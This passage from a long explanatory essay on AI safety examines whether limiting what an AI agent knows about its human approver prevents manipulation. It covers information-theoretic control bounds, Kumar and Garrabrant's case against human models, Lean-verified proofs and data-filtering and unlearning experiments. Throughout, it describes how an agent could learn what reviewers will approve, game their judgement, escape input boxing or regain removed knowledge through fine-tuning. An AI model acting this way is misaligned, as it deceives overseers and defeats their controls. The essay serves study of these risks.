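The proof also shows how P could approve a dangerous result. Suppose A has learned from outside K that H trusts whichever of two trial designs gives the smaller error. A then asks to compare the designs. The comparison looks harmless to P, which doesn't know this about H, but A can use it to work out which design H will trust. The scheme avoids this only by assuming that everything relevant is in K, where P can read it.

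In place of Dalenius's standard, Dwork proposed a relative one, called differential privacy. It requires that no set of outputs from a database program be more than e^ε times as likely with one person's record as without it, or the reverse, where ε is a small number. A harmful disclosure can still happen, but the person's own data won't be the cause. Such a rule would protect H's individual records and let A learn about people in general, but a manipulator of H could use those general facts too. The protection weakens for groups by design, since the purpose of the database is to publish facts about groups. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of an output by at most 11 per cent. For a hundred people's records, the limit is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

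Other privacy researchers accept some leakage in exchange for more useful data. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, study the same publishing problem as Zamani and colleagues. Their "privacy funnel" is a method for finding the blurred version of the useful data that leaks the fewest bits about the private data while keeping at least a chosen number of bits about the useful data. In the 2016 scheme, this would let P enter a less precise result in K, as well as approve or veto.

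For example, suppose one of three treatments works, with a 25 per cent chance that it is a, 25 per cent that it is b and 50 per cent that it is c. H accepts a plan based on the working treatment 20 per cent of the time if it is a, 80 per cent if it is b (perhaps because b resembles a drug H already trusts) and 50 per cent if it is c. Telling A which treatment works gives it 1.5 bits about the treatment and 0.14 bits about H's answer. Telling A only whether the treatment is c gives it 1 bit about the treatment and nothing about H's answer, because the chance of acceptance is 50 per cent whether or not the working treatment is c.

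Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm would find this solution if it had to keep 1 bit of useful information. It starts from the full result and repeatedly merges the two outcomes that reduce the leak most when combined, as long as enough useful information remains. It can miss the best blurring in larger problems. Makhdoumi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any adversary can gain from guessing the private data, however the adversary scores guesses, provided the scores are bounded. The limit is proportional to the square root of the leak, so making the leak a hundred times smaller makes the limit only ten times smaller.

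*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls the case with no leak "perfect privacy". According to *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015), it is possible exactly when the private data are "weakly independent" of the useful data. Roughly, there must be a way to blend different useful results so that what they reveal about the private data cancels out, as it does with a and b. That can help with the early stages of research, but if c is not the answer, A still doesn't know whether to base its plan on a or b, and it must choose one to finish. The blended result can also leak if P's figures are wrong, for example if H would in fact accept a plan based on a 60 per cent of the time.

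### How much control a bit of information gives

Suppose that the designers settle on a measure and a total, and the limit holds. It caps what A knows, while what people care about is what A can do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connect the two. They consider a controller that acts on a system whose state is uncertain, and they measure control by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy. Their main result is

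ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the reduction the controller can achieve when it observes the system first. The right side is the largest reduction it can achieve without observing anything, plus the information that its own state, C, carries about the system's state, X. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction. For example, a controller might only be able to flip a switch or leave it alone, when the switch is equally likely to be on or off. Without observing the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about its position. With one bit of information about the position, it can make sure the switch ends up off.

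Some AI safety researchers think designers could confine an agent of any intelligence by keeping its total information about the outside world below the amount that an escape requires. They call this input boxing. The approach is attractive because an agent can't create Shannon information by thinking harder. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover Benson-Tilsen's limit, which concerns information that an agent gains by thinking. The designers would also have to count whatever the agent knows at the start towards that total.

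The first term on the right is a bigger problem. If the controller also has an action that turns the switch off whatever its position, it needs no information. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls such actions many-to-one because they take many starting states to fewer final ones. It compares control without observation to a throttle or a hand brake, which work the same way whatever the car is doing.

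The bound can guarantee very little. Suppose a computer erases a million random bits when somebody types the right 50-bit code. A blind guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so without the code the expected effect is practically zero. Learning the code takes 50 bits of information and raises the effect to a million bits. The theorem still holds, because the longer paper defines the first term as the most that any one action could achieve from any starting distribution. That includes the case where the code typed is certain to be right, so the first term is already a million. The same problem arises with an approver who can release money or start a factory, because H's yes or no carries at most one bit but may have large effects.

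The bound also weakens when the controller acts repeatedly. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it shows only that some strategy obeys the sum of the single-step limits. Other strategies may exceed that sum because it ignores connections between earlier measurements and the current action. For controllers that run continuously, Touchette and Lloyd count the information gained at each moment relative to the whole history of control.

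### Harm that needs no knowledge of the approver

Benson-Tilsen made a related point without the formula. An agent could gain control of a region without modeling what is in it, by destroying everything there and then rearranging the remains as it liked. It also wouldn't need great power to do enormous damage to what people value. His example was an agent that acquires and detonates weapons of mass destruction, which he noted is easy enough that even humans can do it. For the residents of a city, a bomb is a many-to-one action, because it leaves ruins whatever they were doing or thinking. The agent would need to know physics and how to get the materials, and it might have to deceive a supplier or a guard, but it wouldn't need to know anything about H.

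Although A in the toy model can only submit a plan, H can accept a harmful one without being manipulated. Suppose one in a hundred sincere plans for a cancer drug has a side effect that appears only after ten years, and neither G nor H can detect it. A doesn't need to predict H for such a plan to pass, so limiting A's information about H leaves the rate at one in a hundred. The limit also wouldn't stop a program that A ran in good faith from breaking out of the computer, because H's opinion of cancer trials has no bearing on weaknesses in the software.

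## Can the agent be given work that needs no knowledge of people?

Every rule so far is meant to control what the agent learns about the approver, H, while it works on a task H cares about. Designers could instead have the agent work only on theorems or new materials. It might then have little use for knowledge of people, so nobody would have to veto its computations one by one.

In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that work without human models. They used "human model" to mean any model a system learns from what people say they want, do or approve, as well as any attempt to copy other parts of human thinking. They thought nearly all practical proposals for safe AI relied on such models.

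### A transit system for a new city

Their main example is a highly capable AI system that has to design mass transit for a new city. Its makers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on data about an invented city, and then about some much stranger ones. The designs look sensible, and the system supplies metrics and arguments in their favour. The makers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

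Kumar and Garrabrant thought the decision to use a system's design should depend on whether the system had modelled humans. If it had modelled only transport, a design that looks good probably is good, because a bad design would look good only by accident. A system that had also modelled people might have fitted its design to what they would approve. The reviewers could not easily detect this, because they would be checking the design with the same judgement the system had modelled.

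Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Approval then raises the chance that a design is good from 50 to 90 per cent. Now suppose the system knows what reviewers look for and presents its bad designs so well that reviewers accept 90 per cent of those too. The chance that an approved design is good is then still 50 per cent, so approval is no evidence of quality.

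Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to an exam, where a student's mark reflects what they know if they studied the subject, but how well they take exams if they studied only past papers.

Leaving out human models doesn't make the review fully independent. If the makers reject a strange design, they will probably change the system and try again, which favours versions whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker than in a system that models its reviewers, because such a system can test a design against its model at every step of its search.

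Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later debated Garrabrant on the subject, agreed that the risk is higher when checks are less independent, other things being equal, but thought getting the system's design right mattered far more. He also pointed out that the review tests whether a design matches what people want, so a system that passes must have some information about that. This weakens the contrast, but a system can still know that passengers want short journeys without knowing which faults a tired reviewer will miss.

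Readers of the 2019 argument suggested two ways to get an independent check while keeping models of people. The first was to train the system on a deliberately distorted version of human approval, then test it against the undistorted version. If it still avoided anything that people consider really bad, that would be some evidence that it could also cope with the gap between what people approve and what they actually want. The second was to find many different models that fit people's past verdicts, use half of them to choose an acceptable design, and use the other half to test it. Both ideas would work best against mistakes that differ between judges or models. If all the judges tend to favor confident presentation, all the models fitted to their verdicts may do the same.

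Another reader objected that transit is also an unusually easy case. Journey times and reliability are a large part of what makes a transit system good, and we can measure them without asking anyone's opinion. There is no similarly short description of what people value in general.

### When something goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that ordinary programming errors would do less harm in a system that knew little about human preferences. Their simplest example is an error that reverses a plus or minus sign in the system's objective. A puzzle-solving system with this fault would try to fail at puzzles, while a system built to satisfy people would look for whatever they most dislike.

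OpenAI described a real error of this kind later in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model on human ratings, with a penalty that kept the text close to natural language. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to gibberish, but with both reversed, training kept the text fluent while pushing the model toward low ratings. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only noticed once training had finished.

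The ratings made this failure worse than gibberish, as one would expect from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. But the researchers could correct the error and retrain the model. Shah did not find it plausible that people would build a powerful optimiser, give it a mathematical description of their values, and then be unable to change it. Without an assumption like that, a reversed sign is more embarrassing than catastrophic.

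Kumar and Garrabrant listed further dangers of human models. An outsider could threaten a system that cares about people by threatening those people, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Shah replied that an AI system that doesn't share its owners' values is worse than one that others can threaten. He agreed with them that manipulation is much easier for a system with a good psychological model of its operators.

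Working without human models may also be worthwhile even if it is no safer than other approaches. One reader imagined three safety measures, each with a 60 per cent chance of preventing harm in an accident. The chance that at least one works is 94 per cent if they fail independently, but only 60 per cent if they always fail together. Research that doesn't depend on learning human values could be valuable because it would probably fail for different reasons from research that does.

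### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar system earlier. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user (a "genie") and avoids modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to behaviourists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable for scientists to discuss what went on inside people's heads. An older version of the entry called the system a Butlerian genie, after the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

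Yudkowsky hoped such a genie would understand physical objects and technology extremely well. In an example from Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the genie can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, and its users ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The genie finds a way to build the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. The users then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking time per day.

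A pivotal act, in Arbital's sense, is one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Uploading the researchers would qualify because it would give them almost unlimited time to work out how to make AI safe, though they might still fail. The AI would only have to build the machine, leaving the uploaded researchers to decide what is worth doing with it.

Benson-Tilsen had used nanotechnology to argue the opposite, that finding a reliable design is itself a way to learn what H will accept. The genie's rule avoids this objection because it restricts detailed models of minds, not all information about H's answers. In the earlier example with 2²⁰ plans, the genie could learn that plan 731 was good without breaking its rule, even though it would then also know what H will say.

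But the genie's designers now need another way to recognise a forbidden model. According to Arbital, it would have to reliably detect whenever the AI was trying to model a human, including when it was modelling something that humans had partly affected. The designers again face the problem of disguised computations, which led Benson-Tilsen to measure information.

Arbital considers two broad designs. One is an AI that detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to the approved models. The other is an AI that uses only known algorithms, doesn't improve itself and was never made good at modelling people. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI studied it, and never approve human psychology. This would take constant attention. If the system tried to open a new area of human modelling once a second, the monitors would have 86,400 requests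 to check every day.

In a comment on the entry, the researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons for being sceptical. He would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. Losing control at that point would suggest a deep fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way. This second reason is a stronger objection to relying on the AI's ignorance alone than to using it as one safeguard among several.

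### What the work would be

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it had mastered theorem proving or building objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to use this ability to bring about a better future, and giving a few people, or everyone, access to it wouldn't obviously do that.

The people who set the tasks would have to describe them precisely, without help from any system that models humans. Precise descriptions tend to leave out things that people care about. A transit objective might include journey times and cost but omit noise, or the old market in the path of the fastest route. This is one reason researchers want systems that can work out what people mean. Kumar and Garrabrant didn't know how to automate the translation of what people mean into precise descriptions without human models.

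Tasks also reveal something about the people who set them. A transit system is for human passengers, so its specification has to include something about how they travel. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever designed it. One reader argued that almost every practical concept is implicitly human, except perhaps those of quantum field theory. Another replied that the goal was to avoid particular dangers such as manipulation, not to achieve independence from humans for its own sake. If avoiding those dangers seems to require thinking only in terms of fundamental physics, then the definition of a human model is too broad.

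Human models may also work better. People may want an AI system to take over tasks that humans do well because of how they think. Copying that thinking would bring in a lot of information about people, which would be hard to separate out.

For these reasons, Kumar and Garrabrant thought that designers should decide early whether to use human models, and then either use them very well or avoid them completely. A reader worried that a half-successful attempt to avoid them could be worse than either option, because the remaining human modelling would mostly be implicit and hard to understand. Benson-Tilsen's later work on duplicate concepts raises the same worry.

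### Shah's argument from bits

Shah replied that an AI system that avoids human models must perform much worse. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities.

A general preference for low-impact plans might rule out, say, seven-eighths of the possible behaviours. That is only 3 bits of information, and it leaves a vast number of behaviours to choose from. Shah worried that a system might treat those few bits as enough to decide what to do, and so choose the behaviour with the least impact, which is to do nothing.

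In this picture, the most useful systems obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what people want. But a system with a good idea of what people want already understands people very well, so it has the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. To stay safe in their sense, it must have less of this information, which makes it less useful. Shah compared the voice assistant Siri, which he took to be mostly rule-based, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

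Kumar and Garrabrant listed several lines of research that don't rely on models of humans, such as agents that people can safely interrupt, limits on side effects, and systems sealed off from the world. Shah pointed out that the arguments for these are all about safety, and that such systems will need to model humans to be useful. Benson-Tilsen's rock has the same problem. Shah allowed one possible exception, for tools with a precise formal specification, though he expected their usefulness to be limited.

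The exception matters because the bits don't have to come from a model of people. AlphaZero needed only the rules of its game, which define exactly what counts as winning. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for a general assistant, which has to interpret almost anything its user might ask, and much weaker for a narrow task that somebody can specify completely.

He also doubted that developers could accept the loss of usefulness. They would have to avoid building the most useful systems, which would require either a worldwide agreement or one developer far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act with a limited system. The system would also have to help with that act without considering how society would respond, so people would have to devise most of the plan themselves and rely on the system only for a powerful technology.

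Garrabrant later agreed that he and Kumar had not offered a workable alternative. He illustrated what one might look like with a plan he called unrealistic. Researchers would learn what would be both good and safe to do with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, an AI system with no human models would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer. As with the uploaded researchers, the system would provide only the means, and people would then run the safe procedure on the computer.

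### Where Garrabrant and Shah part

Garrabrant, then at MIRI, and Shah, then at DeepMind, discussed the question in February 2021 and agreed on more than their earlier exchange suggests. Both thought that some tasks give a system much more incentive to model people than others do, and that working without human models would probably fail.

Shah mainly argued that the amount of human modelling depends mostly on the task, not on where the training feedback comes from. Physics would need little of it, while sales or marketing would need a great deal. In an earlier exchange, he gave the example of a system that designs better transistors. Even if a person gave it feedback, the system would mainly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about transistors.

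In some training methods, people judge how a system reasons as well as whether it gets the right answer. Garrabrant argued that these methods bring in a lot of information about people even when the question is about physics, because the overseers have to apply their own sense of what good reasoning is. One such method is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people break a hard question into easier ones and a system learns to reproduce their combined work. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

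Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. A result in physics can be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but reasoning may have no correct standard that is independent of humans. If it has none, feedback on reasoning will contain information about the people who give it, and the system will learn it. Using numbers he made up on the spot, he guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1 per cent in a sales system, which would already have so much.

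Oversight can therefore make a physics system less ignorant of people, when that ignorance was supposed to make it safe. But without oversight, the system would have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and people would find the result harder to understand. Garrabrant thought these were different kinds of danger that nobody yet knew how to compare, so he wanted researchers to work on both.

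His own reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now cared most about whether an overseer could tell good thinking from bad. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, people might learn to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about humans. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system was modelling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, although it would also forbid much harmless thinking. Shah agreed that manipulation was harder to detect but was considerably more optimistic about oversight.

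To enforce such a ban, overseers would need a way to detect when a system is thinking about people. Five years after Benson-Tilsen's draft definition, Garrabrant thought that Shannon's mutual information was not the right tool, and said that the right concept, something like "logical mutual information", had yet to be invented. A participant suggested counting only information about humans that doesn't follow from physics and other background facts. This resembles the earlier proposal to exempt whatever follows from the goal.

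Keeping a system ignorant of humans might not make it safe either. Another participant pointed out that a system which understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it, even if it didn't know they were human. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about people, but he worried that no system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents.

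Shah feared human-free systems more as they became more capable. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman science system could not deceive people it knew nothing about. But a far more intelligent system that wanted resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and might learn about humans very quickly. He had more hope that a system trained with human feedback would actually be trying to help. Overall, he thought training with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about all the approaches, which made him more willing to spend effort on an unlikely one.

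### A program as the approver

Formal mathematics is a good test of this dispute because a program can do H's job. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so confident writing doesn't help an invalid proof pass. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can trust such a check even if the AI system that wrote the proof doesn't share their goals.

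AI systems have recently produced many proofs of this kind. In January 2026, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, working from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a trial in which an agent resolved only nine of the 353 formalised Erdős statements it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark that counts a problem as solved exactly when a checking program accepts the submission.

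In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved a much larger result, the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) noted that his peers had not yet checked the proof, which came with 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

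The following day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library published a joint statement confirming the proof. They had compiled all 175,187 files, compared the formal statement with the original hypothesis, and found no additional unproven assumptions. Several independently written programs also checked the reasoning, so a fault in one checker is less likely to let a false proof through. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

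No reviewer had to judge this proof by reading it, which none could have done. The transit designers would have liked this kind of check, which works equally well no matter how much the system knows about its reviewers.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions it has been given, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, a careless translation might turn a hard conjecture about all whole numbers into a claim about whole numbers that are both larger and smaller than ten. No such numbers exist, so the claim is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

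People therefore still have to check the statement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They could still accept the result because they only had to judge what the program had proved, not how it had done so.

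A valid formal proof can also come with a written explanation that doesn't match it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean check would have been trusting an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

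Designers can close part of this gap by not letting the agent write the statements it proves. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turns written proofs into Lean. People give it the target statements in a separate file, and it has to prove exactly those. It did this for all seven target theorems in two recent papers on Erdős problems. An agent that could write its own statements could mislead people even if the checker accepted only valid proofs.

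People also decide which theorems are worth proving. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Alpöge steered Claude towards certain lines of attack. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a community list of AI work on Erdős problems and found more cases of formalisation, literature search and collaboration with people than of AI systems working alone. A list of problems reveals something about what mathematicians find interesting, as Kumar and Garrabrant expected of abstract tasks, but not much about how to deceive mathematicians.

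Claude and GPT-5.2 Pro, however, are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The successes therefore don't show that a system without human models could have found these proofs. They fit Shah's expectation that learning to reason from people would be much easier than starting from nothing, but they don't prove it, because none of these projects tried to do without human writing. They do show that a system can know a great deal about people and still face a check that this knowledge doesn't help it pass.

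### From theorems to the world

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI system until Bob agrees that it might be safe. By then, the system can only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, which is all that anyone sees. Bob then objects that the system is "now useless".

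He means useless for saving the world. He says most of the work at MIRI is thinking up theorems, and a machine that could only prove them would have advanced its research by perhaps a week or a month. A system that could also suggest theorems would have many more ways to influence what people build. Arbital lists both a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for cancer as achievements that fall short of a pivotal act. Both would be enormously useful by any ordinary standard, and Benson-Tilsen's own example was a cancer cure.

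A comment on the dialogue points out that even the restricted system has some influence if it can decline to answer. If it could prove ten theorems on a list but chose which proofs to hand over, it could produce any of 1,024 sets of results, and its choice might change the direction researchers take.

Mathematicians also want to understand the proofs that a verifier accepts. Researchers are now trying to turn the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis into explanations that specialists can follow. An explanation has to satisfy a human reader, so the reader's judgement matters again. A bad explanation can mislead people about why the theorem is true and what to work on next, though it can't make the theorem false.

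Moving from mathematics to medicine is harder. *Provably safe systems* claims that people can describe the behaviour of physical and even social systems precisely enough to require safety proofs for an AI system's recommendations. For a cancer drug, such a proof would begin with a formal model of the body and conclude that the drug shrinks tumours in that model. Lean could check every step of the proof. Experiments would have to show whether the model is right about actual patients, and until those are finished, someone like H has to judge whether the model is good enough to act on.

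## What have experiments with trained models found about withholding knowledge?

There seems to be no published experiment on the 2016 scheme, which would need a predictor that nobody has built. Benson-Tilsen's post, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *failures of throttling logical information*, relied on thought experiments. Since then, researchers have trained language models with part of their knowledge withheld and measured how much language models can change people's minds with and without personal information. These experiments restrict what a model has read or stored, not what it may compute, so each tests at most one of the assumptions behind the scheme.

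### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The scheme needs an agent that is very good at medicine but ignorant about its approver. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep otherwise capable language models ignorant about a different subject, biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and removed text about biological threats from the training data of some of them.

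The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as the names of groups of viruses. A strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and let through those that looked harmless.

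The researchers then tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but go with expertise in biological weapons. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that guessed would get 25 per cent right. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The last column of the table gives the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

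| Training data | Filtered subject, answers side by side | Filtered subject, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strict filter removed the model's entire lead over guessing on the harder test, but only about two-fifths of it on the easier one. The remaining lead may not reflect knowledge of biology, because question writers leave clues to the right answer. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the original question set. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but weaker clues probably remained.

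The strict filter lowered general ability by half a point, and the milder filter raised it by almost two points. Ignorance of virology is unlikely to improve general ability, so differences of this size probably come from chance or from other changes in the mix of documents. Withholding this subject therefore did almost no harm that the tests could detect. This supports Benson-Tilsen's hope that a system can be ignorant about one thing and capable elsewhere, at least when the one thing is a specialised science.

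The models were small and processed only text. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one got half of the original questions right. The models were not competitive even with other open models of their size. A filter that removes one document in twelve might also have effects that standard tests miss.

### How long the ignorance lasts

A model that never learned a subject stays ignorant of it longer than one that learned it and then had it suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject. They then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the subject stayed the same, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

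Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, review many attempts to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. They conclude that the usual methods hide an ability but leave most of the mechanism that produces it in place. This is one reason a little further training, even on unrelated text, can restore the ability. Benson-Tilsen later worried that a mind would rebuild a forbidden concept in another form, but in these cases the original may never have been removed.

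O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on 305 million tokens (words and pieces of words) from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. But the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two processors.

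Filtering offers much less protection once somebody supplies the facts. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood extra training and supplied text together.

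This result supports the 2016 scheme's check on everything that enters the knowledge base. It also suggests that the check could fail by missing very little, because a model with no background in a subject can use a page about it immediately. An agent that corresponds with its approver, or reads their past decisions, receives pages about the approver as part of its job.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive facts out of a model by default and connect it to a database of them only when it works for trusted users. Designers could handle facts about people similarly, for example by giving a transit system information about passengers but not reviewers.

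### Is knowledge of people as easy to remove?

Biological threats are relatively easy to filter out of training data because few documents discuss them, and those that do use distinctive vocabulary. Some knowledge about an approver is also easy to filter this way. If the approver is a well-known oncologist, designers could remove every document that names her, probably with little harm to the model's knowledge of medicine.

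Knowledge of what people in general find convincing would be harder to filter out than biology, because advertisements, court judgments, novels and scientific papers all contain evidence about it, and no list of technical terms would pick them out. In a check on labelled documents, the biology filter caught 98 per cent of those on the target subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about that subject. This was acceptable because the filter flagged so few documents overall. An equally cautious filter for human judgement might leave very little to train on.

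In one of the four tests of general ability, a model chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday situation, which depends mostly on knowing what people do. A filter that removed knowledge of people should lower that score, so designers could no longer treat a stable score as proof that they had removed only what they meant to.

Filtering worked less well for two other groups of researchers, whose results O'Brien and colleagues discuss. These groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Some kinds of trick prompt worked better on these models than on models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts that come from a small part of the data, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any part of it. The ability to persuade probably includes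 both facts, such as that a certain committee distrusts small trials, and tendencies, such as writing in a confident tone.

Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and capabilities. The effect of a single document is fairly easy to remove. General knowledge that comes from many documents is harder to remove, and a capability that arises from a combination of ordinary skills is hardest, because it can't be traced to a particular document. By this account, skill at persuasion would be hard to remove, since it draws on clear writing, knowledge of the subject and a sense of what the reader already believes.

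Removing dangerous knowledge can also create blind spots. The review's example is a model that no longer understands security flaws and so can't recognise and avoid them in new situations. An agent that doesn't understand how people are misled might likewise fail to notice that its own report was misleading.

The review does mention an aim close to that of 2016. It suggests that new unlearning methods could remove an AI system's knowledge of its own situation, in part because a system could exploit the known biases of its human reviewers to earn higher scores. The review raises this as a possibility for research and offers no experimental evidence for it. The success with biology is therefore only weak evidence about withholding knowledge about people. It suggests that a system could be kept ignorant of one named approver, but it gives very little indication of whether a useful system could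 lack general knowledge of how people judge.

### Filling the gaps from what remains

Leaving information out of the training data offers no protection if the model can work it out anyway. Benson-Tilsen's imaginary agent with vast computing power did this from a short conversation. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that ordinary language models can do something similar, inferring hidden structure from scattered pieces of training data and putting it into words. Suppose the approver is a funding committee, and designers remove every description of what it likes but leave in a few hundred of its decisions. A model with this ability might infer that the committee nearly always supports trials from large hospitals, although no document states this preference.

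The results in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, suggest that the filtered models could not reconstruct the missing facts from the rest of their training data. The models were trained on more than 90 per cent of the original documents but still scored about as well as guessing on the harder test.

The two results may differ partly because the models were missing different kinds of knowledge. Many of the biology questions ask about the outcome of a particular experiment, such as which mutations appeared when a virus spread between animals in a laboratory. A small model can't deduce such an outcome from general biology, and perhaps nobody can. An approver's habits show up in many decisions, so it seems more likely that a model could infer them. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives some reason to think that arbitrary facts stay hidden from a small model, but much less reason to think that habits do.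 More capable models should be better at inferring both.

Barez and colleagues worry more about abilities than about single facts. A model that no longer knows how to break into computers might relearn it from basic programming knowledge, which nobody wants to remove. They consider detecting this an unsolved problem. Testing whether the model can state the removed facts could miss it, because the model might be able to break into computers without ever stating them.

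O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite papers on the filtered subject so that the facts were wrong, and added these papers to the final stage of training. They expected this to make the filtered models' ignorance more durable, but the models' scores on the subject often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's language to exploit clues in the questions, in which case the scores rose without the models getting better at biology.

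Feedback from people can also fill gaps, as Garrabrant had warned in his discussion with Shah. In a common example given by Barez and colleagues, raters comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer one, so language models trained on their ratings write at unnecessary length.

### Persuasion with and without a profile

The safety argument for the 2016 scheme assumes that an agent must be able to predict its approver well in order to manipulate them, though Benson-Tilsen was unsure of this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing that assumption by measuring how much knowing about a person helps a language model persuade them.

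Between December 2024 and May 2025, three studies tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

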